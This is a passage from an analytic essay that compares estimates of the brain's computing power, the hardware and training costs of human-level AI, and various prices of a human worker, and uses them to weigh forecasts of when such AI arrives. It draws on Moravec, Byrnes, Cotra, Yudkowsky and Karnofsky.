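In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out to estimate the cost of closely imitating the brain. An emulation is a computer model that copies a brain's structure in enough detail to behave as the brain does. Its makers would not have to understand how intelligence works, but they would have to know which details to copy. The computing required depends on how fine those details are.

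Grace took three figures from Sandberg and Bostrom. The lowest, 10^18 FLOP/s, covers only the firing of neurons and corresponds to updating 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike is passing. Participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop tended to expect that an emulation would need the firing level, perhaps with some of the electrical and chemical detail. So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range of 10^20 to 10^21 falls between the firing level and the electrical level (10^22), which is reasonable if engineers have to copy neurons without knowing which of their features matter.

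In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked how much computing it would take to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming researchers had learned how to build one a few years earlier. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from early 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. He treated 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on the computing needed, and the card can do about 8 × 10^13.

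Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of spikes and took the low option nearly every time. He thought 10^14 synapses a much better guess than 10^15, because the higher number relied on an unexplained figure from a talk and on a calculation that treated all neurons like the richly connected ones in the cortex. He also preferred 0.1 spikes a second to 1, and he allowed one FLOP per spike. He cited a proposal that the branches of cortical neurons process signals with a few logical ANDs and ORs, although he suspected that the branches do other things as well.

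Byrnes's main argument was that simulating neurons would be a wasteful way to run the brain's learning methods, just as simulating a pocket calculator is a wasteful way to multiply. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps. It can get the same answer by simulating the calculator transistor by transistor, but that is slower by orders of magnitude because it has to track thousands of components from moment to moment. Byrnes guessed that programmers who understood the brain's learning methods could save a factor of perhaps 100, but admitted that he was "stating this without justification".

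In December 2025 he added an example from old video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce it perfectly in software struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times as fast. Yet in the 1990s, less faithful programs had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, only about eight times as fast as the console. Perfect reproduction therefore needed a processor more than 100 times as fast as a playable version did. The example shows that such savings exist, but those programmers could see at once when a game went wrong. Nobody yet knows which features of a neuron can be left out without spoiling the result.

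### Memory and sparse connections

Readers of Byrnes's post objected that he was counting the wrong thing. One accepted 10^14 synaptic events a second for the brain, but pointed out that a graphics card reaches its full speed only on dense grids of numbers. The brain's network is sparse, since most neurons have no link to one another. To run it on a graphics card, a programmer has to fill the gaps with zeros, and the chip spends time multiplying by them. The commenter estimated that this increases the computation at least tenfold. Since the chip would also have to recalculate everything about a hundred times a second, the total came to 10^17 FLOP/s.

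The commenter also considered memory a problem. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and the 4090 can fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second. The commenter estimated that a model with 10^14 synapses would need about a hundred of these cards, however fast each one could calculate.

Another reader multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second, and got 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second, which 17 H100 chips could perform at their full rated speed. But at one byte per connection, the network would occupy 68 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The machine would need 850 chips just to store the network, fifty times as many as it needs for the arithmetic. Even at $2 an hour for each chip, it would cost $1,700 an hour.

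Byrnes's reply depends on his estimate that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, far less than one bit per synapse. He based this partly on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thought GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes and still hold a hundred times as much linguistic and general knowledge as any person. A card that fetches 10^12 bytes a second could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times each second, which he thought was very probably enough for thinking at human speed.

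Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At the new limit, the knowledge would no longer fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the card could read through it only ten times a second. He still kept his 75% estimate, because he thought most of the information would not be in use at any given moment.

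His critics replied that a program that stores its knowledge compactly needs more computation to retrieve each piece, so the brain may use its trillions of extra synapses to reduce that computation. Byrnes responded by comparing the two directly. He roughly estimated that GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a step of text and learn from it. If the whole brain runs at 10^14 FLOP per second, its language areas would use ten times as much as GPT-3 in the third of a second it takes to have a thought. He saw no sign that the brain was getting more thinking out of each FLOP. The comparison assumes that a GPT-3 step and a human thought are worth about the same, which is hard to defend for anything beyond fluent language.

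The memory objection is the best reason to think that Byrnes's machine is too small. It could raise his estimate by two or three orders of magnitude, far less than the six or seven that separate his estimate from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.

### Where the powers of ten come from

The estimates built up from neurons differ on five main assumptions.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Powers of ten |
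|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each spike | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Complexity of a neuron | as in the simple model | 1,000 times greater | 3 |
| How often a neuron computes | when it fires | 100 times as often | 2 |

The first three rows account for all of Carlsmith's range. The last two are Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's corrections, which add more uncertainty than the first three combined. Taking the high value in every row would give 10^22. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's result is lower because its implied starting point is near the middle of Carlsmith's range.

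They may also have counted some complexity twice. Carlsmith's allowance of up to 100 FLOP per spike already leaves room for the possibility that neurons do more with a signal than add it up. If the starting point of 10^15 to 10^16 includes part of that allowance, multiplying by another 1,000 for complexity counts that part twice. The correction for timing is easier to defend, because others have made similar ones. The commenter who arrived at 10^17 assumed a hundred updates a second, and Sandberg and Bostrom's firing level corresponds to a thousand.

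The estimates lead to very different dates when converted to money at the 2023 price of $2.50 an hour for 10^15 FLOP/s. The table uses two rates of improvement from 2023: the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured, and a hundredfold gain every twenty years, the most that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. It includes the median forecast that Byrnes found on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where 108 people predicted how much computing a human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration.

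| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2023 | Below $25 at 49% a year | Below $25 at a hundredfold in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | $0.25 | already | already |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | $2.50 | already | already |
| Carlsmith, top of range | 10^17 | $250 | 2029 | 2033 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | $750 | 2032 | 2038 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing | 10^18 | $2,500 | 2035 | 2043 |
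| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10^20 | $250,000 | 2046 | 2063 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10^21 | $2.5 million | 2052 | 2073 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10^22 | $25 million | 2058 | 2083 |

Every amount of computing in Carlsmith's range becomes affordable by 2033, even at the slower rate. A forecaster who accepts that range should therefore give the cost step a probability well above 16%. Someone who holds the pessimistic view needs either a brain estimate above about 10^18 or a reason to think that AI programs will use computing much less efficiently than brains do.

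Human-level AI could need far more computing than the brain for a reason that doesn't depend on the biology of neurons. Byrnes ranked first among his own doubts the possibility that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computing, and make up for it with scale. A machine could then need 10^20 FLOP/s even though a brain uses the equivalent of 10^15. *GATE* makes a smaller allowance of this kind for the hardest tasks. The top of its range works out at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or $7,500 an hour at the 2023 price, which is far below the figures of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

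The error could also be in the other direction, since a machine may not need everything a brain has. Byrnes quotes a remark by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no bigger than a crow's would be better than people at science if it were designed for science. Chess turned out to be an unusually easy case, and he acknowledged that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, though how much better is unknown.

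### Whether ten steps understate the odds

The forecast also depends on multiplying ten probabilities together. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%, which sounds generous for any one step, but their product is 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the complaint and asked in their paper whether their framework was a trick. Multiplying their probabilities is legitimate because each one is conditional on the earlier steps. The method doesn't always produce tiny numbers either. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, which requires an average probability of about 91% across ten steps.

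The method is valid, but small errors in the same direction can change its result greatly. Suppose the true chance of failure at each step is half what the authors thought. The cost step would rise from 16% to 58%, the algorithms step from 60% to 80%, and the other steps similarly. The product would then be 12%, thirty times their answer. They wrote that any answer above 10% seems to require unreasonably high probabilities, but for the cost step, at least, 58% would not be unreasonable to somebody who accepts Carlsmith's range.

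It is also hard to make each probability conditional on the success of the earlier steps. Suppose AI is either easy or hard, with equal odds, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.1%. The true chance that all ten succeed is 17%, because one success is strong evidence that AI is easy. A careful forecaster would give the first step 50%, the second 82% and the third 89%. People who work down a list of obstacles seldom raise their estimates that steeply.

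Several of the ten steps do share a cause. If the brain does less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought, a human-level machine is cheaper to run and the world needs fewer chips, so the third and fifth steps both become easier. If both were certain, the product would rise from 0.4% to 5.4%. Success at the first two steps would also be evidence for the third. Running one machine at $250,000 an hour for a year would cost $2.2 billion, and researchers would probably need many such years to invent the algorithms and teach the machine to learn faster than people. If they manage that by 2043, the machine will probably have cost less than $250,000 an hour to run. The 16% estimate for the third step is supposed to take this into account already, but it looks low if the first two steps have succeeded.

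Critics in the online discussion also suspected that the same difficulties were counted more than once. One noted that the 60% for algorithms seemed to be based on how often complicated projects go wrong in practice, which should already include some of the failures in the later steps. The critic asked what exactly the 60% was the probability of.

Christiano also objected that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI, and counted this among the most important considerations in forecasting it. If AI systems speed up chip design and AI research before they can do everything else, the ten steps get easier together, and past rates of progress are a poor guide to any of them. In the discussion of the paper, its defenders replied that the forecast did allow for help from narrower systems and from human-level ones that are still too expensive for most work. But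 an AGI cannot help build the computers needed to train it, and they did not expect its predecessors to cause an explosion in the construction of chip factories and power plants. This reply is stronger for factories than for software, because three or four of the five missing orders of magnitude were supposed to come from better programs, which don't require any construction.

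## The view that the price of hardware does not decide the date

Moravec and the pessimists agree that human-level AI has to wait until enough hardware is cheap, but differ over how much is enough. Other writers reject that assumption for two reasons. Some argue that researchers lack knowledge, which cheap hardware can't supply, so human-level AI could arrive long after the hardware is affordable. Others argue that developers don't need to wait, because one expensive training run can produce a model that does many people's work at once. If they are right, the first human-level system could cost thousands of times as much as a person.

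### Whose computers set the pace

Moravec's main evidence was that AI programs got better when AI researchers got faster computers. Hanson asked whether he meant the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one that anyone in the field could use. If progress depends on the typical computer, a funder could speed up the field by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec had to show how fast that computer was between 1960 and 1990, but he gave figures for typical ones.

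His objection about researchers' choice of fields also counted against Moravec's examples. Programs for chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved as computers did, but researchers already thought that computer speed limited those fields. Chess programs could therefore improve as computers got faster even if faster computers did nothing for the rest of AI, where researchers blamed slow progress on the huge amount of knowledge people would have to encode.

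Moravec replied that AI laboratories could not have bought a serious supercomputer even by pooling their budgets, and that cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer already ran at 20. As for dismissing researchers, he calculated that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would give each remaining site a hundred times the computing, a gain of about seven years. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%.

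Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, sharing a tenth of the money among a hundredth of the researchers would still be a good bargain, because each researcher would have ten times as much computing as before.

Moravec thought the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He wrote that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he conceded that a sudden, large increase in computing power would expose other bottlenecks, that bigger AI systems would need far more experiments and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and that a company that gave its researchers more computing power might not speed up their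 work in proportion.

Hanson ended with a thought experiment in which a research field could grow to any size without getting less efficient. The best plan would then be to stop AI research immediately and hire millions of researchers the day the hardware became cheap. Hardly anyone would recommend this, because discoveries build on earlier ones, and that takes years no matter what the hardware costs.

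Another commentator, the engineer Dan Clemmensen, guessed that somebody could match Deep Blue's computing power by adding less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a good desktop computer. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "merely" programming. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue had a thirtieth of a brain's computing power, so by Clemmensen's guess, enough chips to match a brain would have cost under $180,000 in 1998, far below the $1 million at which Grace expected somebody to build the machine. Nobody tested the guess, but if it was roughly right, a lack of knowledge is the obvious explanation for the absence of human-level AI.

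### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, made a more general objection. Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, argued that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing is available;
- how much people know about building minds;
- how much computing it takes to build a mind at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can graph the growth of computing but not of the relevant knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much computing each level of knowledge requires. As knowledge grows, the computing required falls. Yudkowsky accepted that it would eventually meet the rising amount available, but saw no way to tell when. Moravec had in effect replaced the unknown requirement with a fixed number, the amount of computing a brain does.

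To show the flaw in that number, Yudkowsky compared it with the brain's power use. Nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses. Computers and brains use energy in very different ways, so the comparison is useless. He argued that they will also use computation in very different ways, and that people find the comparison of computing power more convincing only because they know less about computation than about energy.

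He was confident that a good enough design would need less computing than the brain. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred sequential steps in a quick act of perception, and it compensates by doing a vast number of things in parallel. A chip can take billions of sequential steps a second. A fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse is not generally true, so a skilled designer has options that evolution lacked.

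Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered the comparison in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines had shown roughly insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and if they were just beginning to succeed at vision and speech as their power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure, and he thought computation was one. He saw more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's computational efficiency than its energy efficiency.

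Karnofsky's reply is a good defence of using computing power as a rough indicator of progress. It gives less support to a particular date, since machines could improve steadily as computing power grows and still reach human level at a hundredth or a hundred times the brain's estimated computing power.

### What old software can do with new hardware

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware, arguing that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI and its software had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, objected that even a constant number of researchers adds to knowledge every year. She asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 however much computing they were given.

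Christiano offered some evidence from chess by comparing Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with later software and hardware. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, and modern hardware could have won it for less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware had therefore contributed far more by the 1995 standard of play, but software looks much more important by the standard programs reached in 2015, because the old programs could not play that well on any practical amount of computing.

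Moravec used computer chess as his best example of progress driven by hardware, and the example partly supports him. It also shows that a forecast based on hardware prices can work when existing methods need only more computing to reach the goal, but not when the goal needs a method that nobody has found.

Language models complicate Hanson's distinction between fields that lack speed and fields that lack knowledge. They acquired a great deal of knowledge without anyone encoding it by hand, because developers could afford enough computing to train them on huge amounts of text. Faster computers did help to gather Moravec's terabytes. But a reader commenting on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* called this lucky, since people had already written the text and a model can learn from it by predicting the next word. The reader knew of no equally obvious training data for many other skills,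 and thought forecasts based on computing alone overlooked this problem.

Yudkowsky also cited failed forecasts, chiefly a prediction of human-level AI in 2010 that he attributed to Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Several commenters thought he had misread it. In the passage Christiano quoted, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Another commenter found a heading that put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. Yudkowsky credited Moravec with predicting almost exactly when supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second. The book is therefore weaker evidence against forecasting from hardware than Yudkowsky suggested.

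### One training run, many copies

The other argument against waiting for cheap hardware starts from Moravec's own point that a developer can train a program once and then copy it. One can calculate how much the copies must work to repay the cost of training.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model that can do the work of someone who costs $50 an hour, and each hour of the model's work then costs $5 in hardware and electricity. The full cost per hour also includes a share of the training cost, which shrinks as copies of the model work more hours in total.

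| Total hours worked by all copies | Training cost per hour | Full cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | about $1 billion |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $1,005 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $6 |

If the model does a million hours of work, about what 480 people do in a year of 40-hour weeks, it costs twenty times as much as they do. At a billion hours, the work of about 480,000 people, it costs less than an eighth as much as they do. The developer breaks even at about 22 million hours, or a year's work by some 10,700 people, when the $45 saved on each hour has paid for the training.

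A developer can't be sure in advance that the training will succeed. If the developer puts the chance of success at q, the project is worth trying when

q × N × (H − m) > T

where N, H and T are, as before, the total hours worked, the human's hourly cost and the cost of training, and m is what it costs to run the model for an hour. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the billion-dollar model needs a market of 222 million hours. That is still a small part of the work done in a large economy, so the size of the market and the developer's confidence matter more here than the price of any one machine.

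Making more copies of a model spreads the cost of training over more sales, but each copy still costs money to run. If the model costs $60 an hour to run, the developer loses $10 on every hour sold at $50, and selling more hours increases the loss. The price of hardware therefore still limits how widely people use the model, even if a few customers have work worth more than $60 an hour.

### Cotra's model

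In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast that replaced the price of one brain with the cost of training. She asked when some developer would be able and willing to pay for enough computing to train "transformative" AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of her report, defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Training becomes affordable in the first year in which

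S × F ≥ R

where S is the most that anyone will spend on a training run, F is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and R is the number of FLOP that the training needs.

Cotra still used the brain to estimate R in this model. In the versions she trusted most, she estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a brain, and how many examples it would need to learn from. She also considered how much computing a person's brain does while the person grows up, and how much all animal brains did during evolution before humans appeared. She gave a 10% chance that no amount of computing would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

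She also assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts that limit at $233 billion for the United States in 2021. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computing required every two to three years.

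A simplified calculation shows how these numbers lead to a date. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, Cotra gave even odds that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, it falls to 2.5 × 10^34 by 2025. A billion dollars then buys about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 60 million times too little. Each year spending grows by 41%, a dollar buys 32% more computation, and algorithms improve by 32%, so the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.5. It closes after twenty years, in 2045, or about a year later with the limit on spending. Cotra's full model, which used a wide range of requirements, gave a later median date. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports its forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

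This calculation does not include wages. It does include hardware prices, but they account for only about 30% of the yearly progress, and a developer can make up for expensive hardware by spending more.

### A ceiling on the date

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different number. He calculated that if computing requirements halve every two to three years, methods from before deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) should reproduce anything AI could do in 2021 with only about fifty times the computing. He found that conclusion absurd. He also expected developers to find a way that needed less computing than training a brain-sized network, since they are always looking for one.

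Karnofsky agreed that cheaper methods might come first, and said that this was why the forecast was useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treated the date as a rough upper limit, because once the expensive method is affordable, somebody will have built transformative AI by that method or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the expensive method works, and he suspected that networks like GPT-3 would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's.

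Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, finds that the expected break with existing methods has not come, although in about 2024 models began to benefit from doing more computing before they answer. It judges Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing to be close, and her estimate of algorithmic progress to be badly wrong. She assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of how much computing it took to match an image-recognition program from 2012. Progress on that easy task had been slower than progress at the frontier of AI, and she reduced the rate further to be cautious.

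The correction changes the date a great deal. Algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the computing used in training grows 3.6-fold, so effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year. If the requirement had fallen threefold each year from 2020, the gap in the simplified calculation would be a factor of only about a million in 2025 and would close in about 2031. John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model and got 2030.

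Yudkowsky was wrong that the method was reaching its limit, but he had good reason to distrust the forecast of knowledge, which is the part that failed. With the corrected figures, hardware prices also matter less than Cotra thought. If computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, it accounts for only about a sixth of the growth in effective computing. Larger budgets and better algorithms account for most of the rest.

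### What laboratories have paid

Moravec told Villa that too few people would expect a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars to pay off, but by 2025 companies were spending billions on AI.

The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it published its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* separates the cost of serving customers from the computing used for training, research and the company's own work. The last of these figures are minimum estimates.

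| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Left after serving customers | $0.14 billion | $13.91 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In the first half of 2025, the money left after serving customers paid for only about 12% of the computing in the last row. Investors paid for the rest, so they must have believed that later models would earn it back. A year later, the money left after serving customers covered that computing more than twice over, though the company still had other large costs, including fees to the cloud companies that resell its models. The two rows describe different models, since customers were paying for finished ones while the company was training their successors.

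Spending has continued to rise. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. These sums include the cost of serving customers, and neither company says how much went into a single model.

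A single training run costs much less than a laboratory's yearly budget. A study summarised by Longterm Wiki found that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. On that trend, the largest run of 2025 would have cost about $170 million, so Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for that year was roughly two years early. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with those of people who had done well in forecasting tournaments. Their typical forecast for the largest run by 2024 was $35 million, which was too low.

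Moravec was therefore wrong that nobody would spend such sums on a machine that could not yet replace a person. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Companies could pay for such models because customers would buy help with some tasks, such as programming, long before an AI could do everything a human worker does.

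Some of the money is also a bet of the kind Villa proposed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Whether the companies paid early in Moravec's sense depends on how much computing a brain does. By his own estimate, $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing in about 2023, so the billions they invested after that, when the hardware was already cheap, are not evidence against his timing. But if a brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, matching it still cost about $250 an hour in 2023, and the companies were already investing heavily when the hardware for one artificial worker cost several times a professional's wage.

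## Which price of a human being the machine has to beat

A machine that costs $250 an hour is expensive compared with a professional's wage, but a wage is only one way to price a person. Bowden in effect used another, the cost of raising a child. A forecaster could also use the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to decide how much to spend on safety. These prices measure different things, and as lump sums, American figures for them range from about $230,000 to $14.2 million.

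### What it costs to raise a child

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has tracked the cost of raising a child since 1960. According to USDA's *The Cost of Raising a Child* (2017), a middle-income married couple with two children spent about $12,980 on each child in 2015. For a child born that year, the department projected a total of $233,610 from birth through age 17. It bases its estimates on a national survey of what households buy. The department has published no newer estimate and is reviewing its methods, according to USDA's *Expenditures on Children by Families*.

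LendingTree, an online loan company, more recently estimated the cost of raising a child at $303,418, based mainly on data from 2024, according to FOX 13 News' *The 'bare bones' cost of raising a child has spiked* (2026). That excludes college, which CBS News puts at about $38,000 a year, or $152,000 for four years.

Families pay only part of the cost of raising a child. Taxpayers pay for most schools, and parents also give a great deal of time. David Blazar and colleagues at the University of Maryland used ten national datasets from 2010 to 2023 to add up public spending, family spending and family time. The total was $502,152 for the average child up to age 18, according to the university's *Young children from different backgrounds face large disparities in investments*.

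Even that is too low. NEPC's *How Much Does It Really Cost to Raise a Child?* (2026) points out that the study counts only the cost of a pupil's main teachers, about $6,000 a year, which is less than half of what a public school spends on each pupil. Counting the rest would add at least $78,000 over thirteen years of school and bring the total to at least $580,000. The study's total ranges only from $471,038 for the poorest fifth of families to $557,382 for the richest, so a single average is good enough for a rough comparison.

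Raising a person is more like training a model than buying a computer, since it comes before any useful work. But nobody can copy an educated person, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, so each worker has to be raised separately. If a model costs $1 billion to train and its developer runs 100,000 copies, training costs $10,000 a copy, while raising a person costs $580,000. Above about 1,700 copies, training the model costs less than raising the same number of people, though each copy still needs hardware to run on.

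### What an employer pays

*The Monetary Value of a Human Life*, a discussion forum post, uses OECD figures for 2022 to equate $9.6 million with about 124 times the average American annual wage, which implies a wage of about $77,400 a year, or $37 an hour for a 40-hour week. This figure is second-hand, but a more precise one would not help much because the people a machine might replace earn such different amounts. Grace used $50 an hour, and AI Impacts used "very roughly" $100. Employers pay payroll taxes and often health insurance on top of the wage.

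Over a 40-year career, the average wage adds up to $3.1 million. At 3% interest, that is equivalent to about $1.8 million at the start of the career. But an employer pays wages over time and can stop if there is no more work, whereas the owner of a computer has already paid for it.

The wage overstates what a machine is worth if somebody has to check its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck to growth is the cost of human verification, not automation. Suppose a person on the average wage spends fifteen minutes checking each human-equivalent hour of the machine's output. Checking then costs about $9, so that output is worth $28 to the employer. The price threshold falls by a quarter, and it would fall to zero if checking took as long as doing the work.

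A machine can also be worth more than one person's wage. Brown thought of computers as amplifiers of human abilities and wrote that one person with a computer may replace many people at certain tasks. If one person with a machine does the work of five, the employer saves four wages.

Wages will probably change if human-level machines become common. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages move towards the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, or what that computing could earn in its best alternative use. Today's wage is therefore a reasonable benchmark for the first machines, which will be too few to affect it, but a poor one once they are common.

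### What people pay for a small cut in risk

Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,420 for a safer road that lowers each person's risk of death by one in 10,000. Together they pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. This total is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025.

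The department took its starting figure of $9.1 million for 2012 from recent empirical studies. It raises the figure each year for inflation and for growth in real incomes, and its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* assumes that a 1% rise in income raises the value by 1%. If AI makes people richer, this figure will rise too.

Other official figures differ. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission cites a median of about $7 million from studies of labour, product and housing markets. It also reports that the White House budget office's recommended range goes up to roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars.

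None of these figures is what someone would pay for a whole person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses $10 million, which he calculates is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Hardly anyone could pay that much even to avoid certain death. The figure makes sense only when multiplied by a small risk, as Jones does when he estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Even that exceeds yearly US output per person, which is about $85,000.

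The value of a statistical life is also unrelated to the cost of producing a person. In April 2024 the Commission issued guidance that doubled the figure for people under 18, to about $26 million, in some of its calculations. In February 2026 it withdrew the guidance and went back to one value for all ages, which halved the figure for children in those calculations even though the cost of raising a child had not halved. The figure doesn't measure what a person's work is worth either, since a single value for all ages treats a retired person the same as someone starting a career.

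One variant of the cost argument holds that human-level AI must arrive, at the latest, once the machine costs less than society will pay to save a life. This makes the threshold far easier to reach. A forecaster who compares the machine's purchase price directly with that amount, $14.2 million, can predict human-level AI while the machine still costs more than ten times what Grace thought a buyer would pay.

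But society pays that money to prevent a death, and a machine that does a person's work does not usually prevent one. An employer who can hire somebody for $37 an hour has no reason to pay more because the government values that person's life at $14.2 million. *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the figure even in debates about human extinction, because agencies use it in specific circumstances and inconsistently. The figure fits those debates better than the labour market because they concern the risk of death.

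The value of a life does belong in the comparison when the job is dangerous. If a machine replaces a worker who has a one in 10,000 chance of dying on the job each year, the reduction in risk is worth $1,420 a year. That is 68 cents per hour of work, or less than 2% of the average wage.

The first human-level machine may still be worth paying $14.2 million for, because it could lead to better machines, as Good and Villa both argued. Their argument depends on what the machine can do, so it would be just as strong if agencies valued a life at half as much.

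### The thresholds side by side

The cost formula uses hourly costs, so these prices all have to be converted. A person who works 40 hours a week for 40 years works 83,200 hours, so an upbringing that costs $580,000 comes to about $7 an hour. The table gives the highest price worth paying for a machine that lasts three years, ignoring interest, electricity and training. With 10% interest on the machine, each maximum would be about a sixth lower.

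| Yardstick | Amount | Per hour of work | Threshold, 40 hours a week | Threshold, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing, family spending only (USDA) | $233,610 | $2.81 | $17,500 | $74,000 |
| Upbringing, including public spending and family time | $580,000 | $7 | $43,500 | $183,000 |
| Average wage | $77,400 a year | $37 | $232,000 | $978,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $171 | $1.07 million | $4.49 million |

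If a human being is priced at the value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, the threshold for a machine is at most $4.49 million. It is lower because the machine lasts three years, while a person works for forty. Even if machines run day and night, it takes more than three of them to supply as many hours as one career.

The same correction applies to the cost of raising a child. A $500,000 machine costs less to buy than a person costs to raise ($580,000), but it costs more per hour. If it works day and night, the machine costs $19 an hour, almost three times the hourly cost of the upbringing.

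### Who pays and who chooses

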